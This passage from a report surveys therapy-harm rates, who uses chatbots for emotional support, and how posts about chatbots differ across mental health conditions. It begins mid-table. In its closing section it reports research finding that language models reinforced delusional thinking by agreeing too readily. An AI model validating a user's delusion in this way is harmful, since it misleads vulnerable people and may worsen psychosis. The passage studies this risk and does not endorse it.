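| Bisexual or other | 30 of 320 | 9% | 1.97 (1.31–2.99) |

The odds ratios in the last column are adjusted for age, waiting time, type of therapy and several other factors. An odds ratio of 2.5 means that the odds of reporting harm were two and a half times those in the comparison group. The intervals are wide because the numbers are small, with only 16 Black patients reporting lasting harm. The figures for mixed-ethnicity patients and for lesbian and gay patients are compatible with no difference.

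People over 65 reported less harm than the youngest adults. Patients who weren't sure what kind of therapy they had received reported more harm than those who knew (8% against 5%), as did patients who didn't feel they had received enough information beforehand (8% against 5%). Both differences remained significant after adjustment. Patients in psychodynamic therapy, the tradition most associated with interpretation, also reported lasting harm more often (9%), but that difference disappeared after adjustment and came from only 32 people.

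The survey measured reported harm, but nobody asked these patients whether a therapist had misread their feelings. Racism, poor interpreters or therapists who knew little about the patients' lives could explain the differences, among other things. Misreading could plausibly explain them too, given how Elfenbein and Ambady's majority groups performed, but this is conjecture. Crawford and colleagues suggest that therapists may need more training in working with clients from other cultures.

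The rates are open to more basic doubts. Only 19% of the questionnaires came back in usable form, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, or less likely if they wanted nothing more to do with the service. Some respondents were still in treatment, so they couldn't know how long an effect would last. The team had no diagnoses, so it couldn't tell whether people with borderline personality disorder, for example, fared worse.

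Other surveys have found much higher rates by asking about any unwanted effect. *The preliminary development and psychometric properties of the Psychotherapy Side Effects Scale* lists estimates from Crawford's 5.2% to about 41% among young patients. In *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, which used a random national sample, 56.6% of patients reported at least one negative effect that they blamed on their treatment. The most common was the return of unpleasant memories, which may be a normal part of therapy that works. Slightly under a fifth of the people in the sample had trouble understanding the treatment or the therapist, which is the reverse of a therapist failing to understand them, though the two may often occur together.

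### Who asks chatbots for emotional support

Young people are the group most likely to bring their feelings to a chatbot. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so most weren't replacing their friends. Few thought their AI companion was wonderful, and the usual rating in most countries was medium.

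Children start using chatbots well before 15. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, an American mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or help when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. In a Common Sense Media survey, nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, although most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13.

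The figures for American adults are lower. In a Pew Research Center survey reported in O'Sullivan's *AI as a secret confidant* (2026), 10% of adults, and 20% of those under 30, used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) reports that 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social involvement with AI, which is a broader category.

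These surveys show who would be exposed if chatbots misread people, but none measured how often that happens. The JED Foundation found that students who used AI when in distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Its researchers caution that the AI may have contributed to this, or that students who were already struggling may have been more likely to turn to it. Gallup found that loneliness was more common among those who used AI as a friend, but the direction of cause is unclear there too.

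Following people over time can show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports a study that tracked more than 2,000 people for 12 months, and concludes that talking to chatbots doesn't relieve loneliness. OPB quotes the psychologist Anne Maheux as saying that preliminary data suggest chatbot use and poor mental health may each contribute to the other in young people. But even if chatbots make some people lonelier, the cause could be the hours spent typing, so a chatbot that read every feeling correctly might have the same effect.

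How someone uses a chatbot probably matters more than how much they use it. A teenager who chats with one daily and argues with it may be safer than one who asks it a single question, at a bad moment, about what is wrong with her. Claude users who told it "you know better than me" are more worrying than heavy users in general. Gallup found that young people with no trusted adult outside their family were much more likely to have no friendships of any of the kinds in the study. If a chatbot suggested to one of these teenagers that she was angry, she would have few people to ask whether it was right. Such teenagers may adopt more wrong labels, but that is conjecture.

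Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed 1,343 people in seven Western countries who already used AI for emotional support. Among educated and better-off users, those who trusted the AI more used it more. Older and poorer users' use depended instead on practical benefits, such as having it available at any hour. Using a chatbot without trusting it doesn't necessarily put older and poorer people at greater risk, because doubt may protect them from adopting what it says about them. The better-off users could be more easily persuaded. The survey didn't test which group is more at risk.

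### Differences between mental health conditions

In *LLM Use for Mental Health*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared how people write about chatbots in connection with different conditions. They collected posts from six social media platforms between January 2023 and September 2025, and used an AI model to label each one for the condition, the writer's attitude and what the chatbot had been useful or harmful for. The final set had 38,277 posts.

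Posts about ADHD were the most positive, averaging 0.72 on a scale where zero is neutral, and posts about autism averaged 0.56. People mostly described practical help, such as organising their thoughts or getting through a routine, and those writing about autism often valued feedback too. Autistic people may find it a relief to talk to something that doesn't judge their face or voice, but the posts don't establish that.

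Posts about anxiety and depression were more mixed, at around 0.36. Those about anxiety were more likely than others to mention depending on the chatbot. OPB quotes a 15-year-old who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" He had told it how he felt, so comforting him wasn't a misreading. The risk is that each reassurance wears off and an anxious person asks again, without learning that they can bear not knowing. Therapists who treat anxiety have long worried about the same pattern in families.

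Posts about schizophrenia and related conditions were strongly negative, at −0.57. Many described confusion, fear, or a chatbot that seemed to confirm a delusion. This is the clearest difference in the study, but it is between posts rather than patients. Li and colleagues had no medical records, and a post about schizophrenia and ChatGPT may come from a worried brother or a stranger commenting on the news. People who had an uneventful conversation also had less reason to write about it.

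### When agreement does the harm

A chatbot can harm people with delusions even when it reads their feelings correctly. Suppose a man writes that he is terrified because his neighbours are sending him signals through the wall. If the chatbot replies that anyone would be terrified with neighbours like that, it has named his feeling correctly but has also accepted his explanation for it. He now has what looks like an independent opinion that the signals are real.

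Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite research in which language models reinforced delusional thinking by agreeing too readily. The larger and newer models available at the time did no better. Researchers measured the models' replies directly, but it is much harder to establish how often such replies worsen psychosis, because people who are becoming ill may both talk to chatbots more and get worse anyway.

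The opposite reply is also risky. If the chatbot tells the man that he isn't really afraid of his neighbours and that his fear is a symptom, it may be right about the cause, but he will think it doesn't believe him. He may stop talking to it, or to anyone else who might have persuaded him to see a doctor. Clinicians usually try to acknowledge the fear without endorsing the explanation. For instance, they might say that it sounds frightening and ask how long he has gone without sleep. A good therapist would respond the same way to a client who was angry with her sister for something the sister might not have done.
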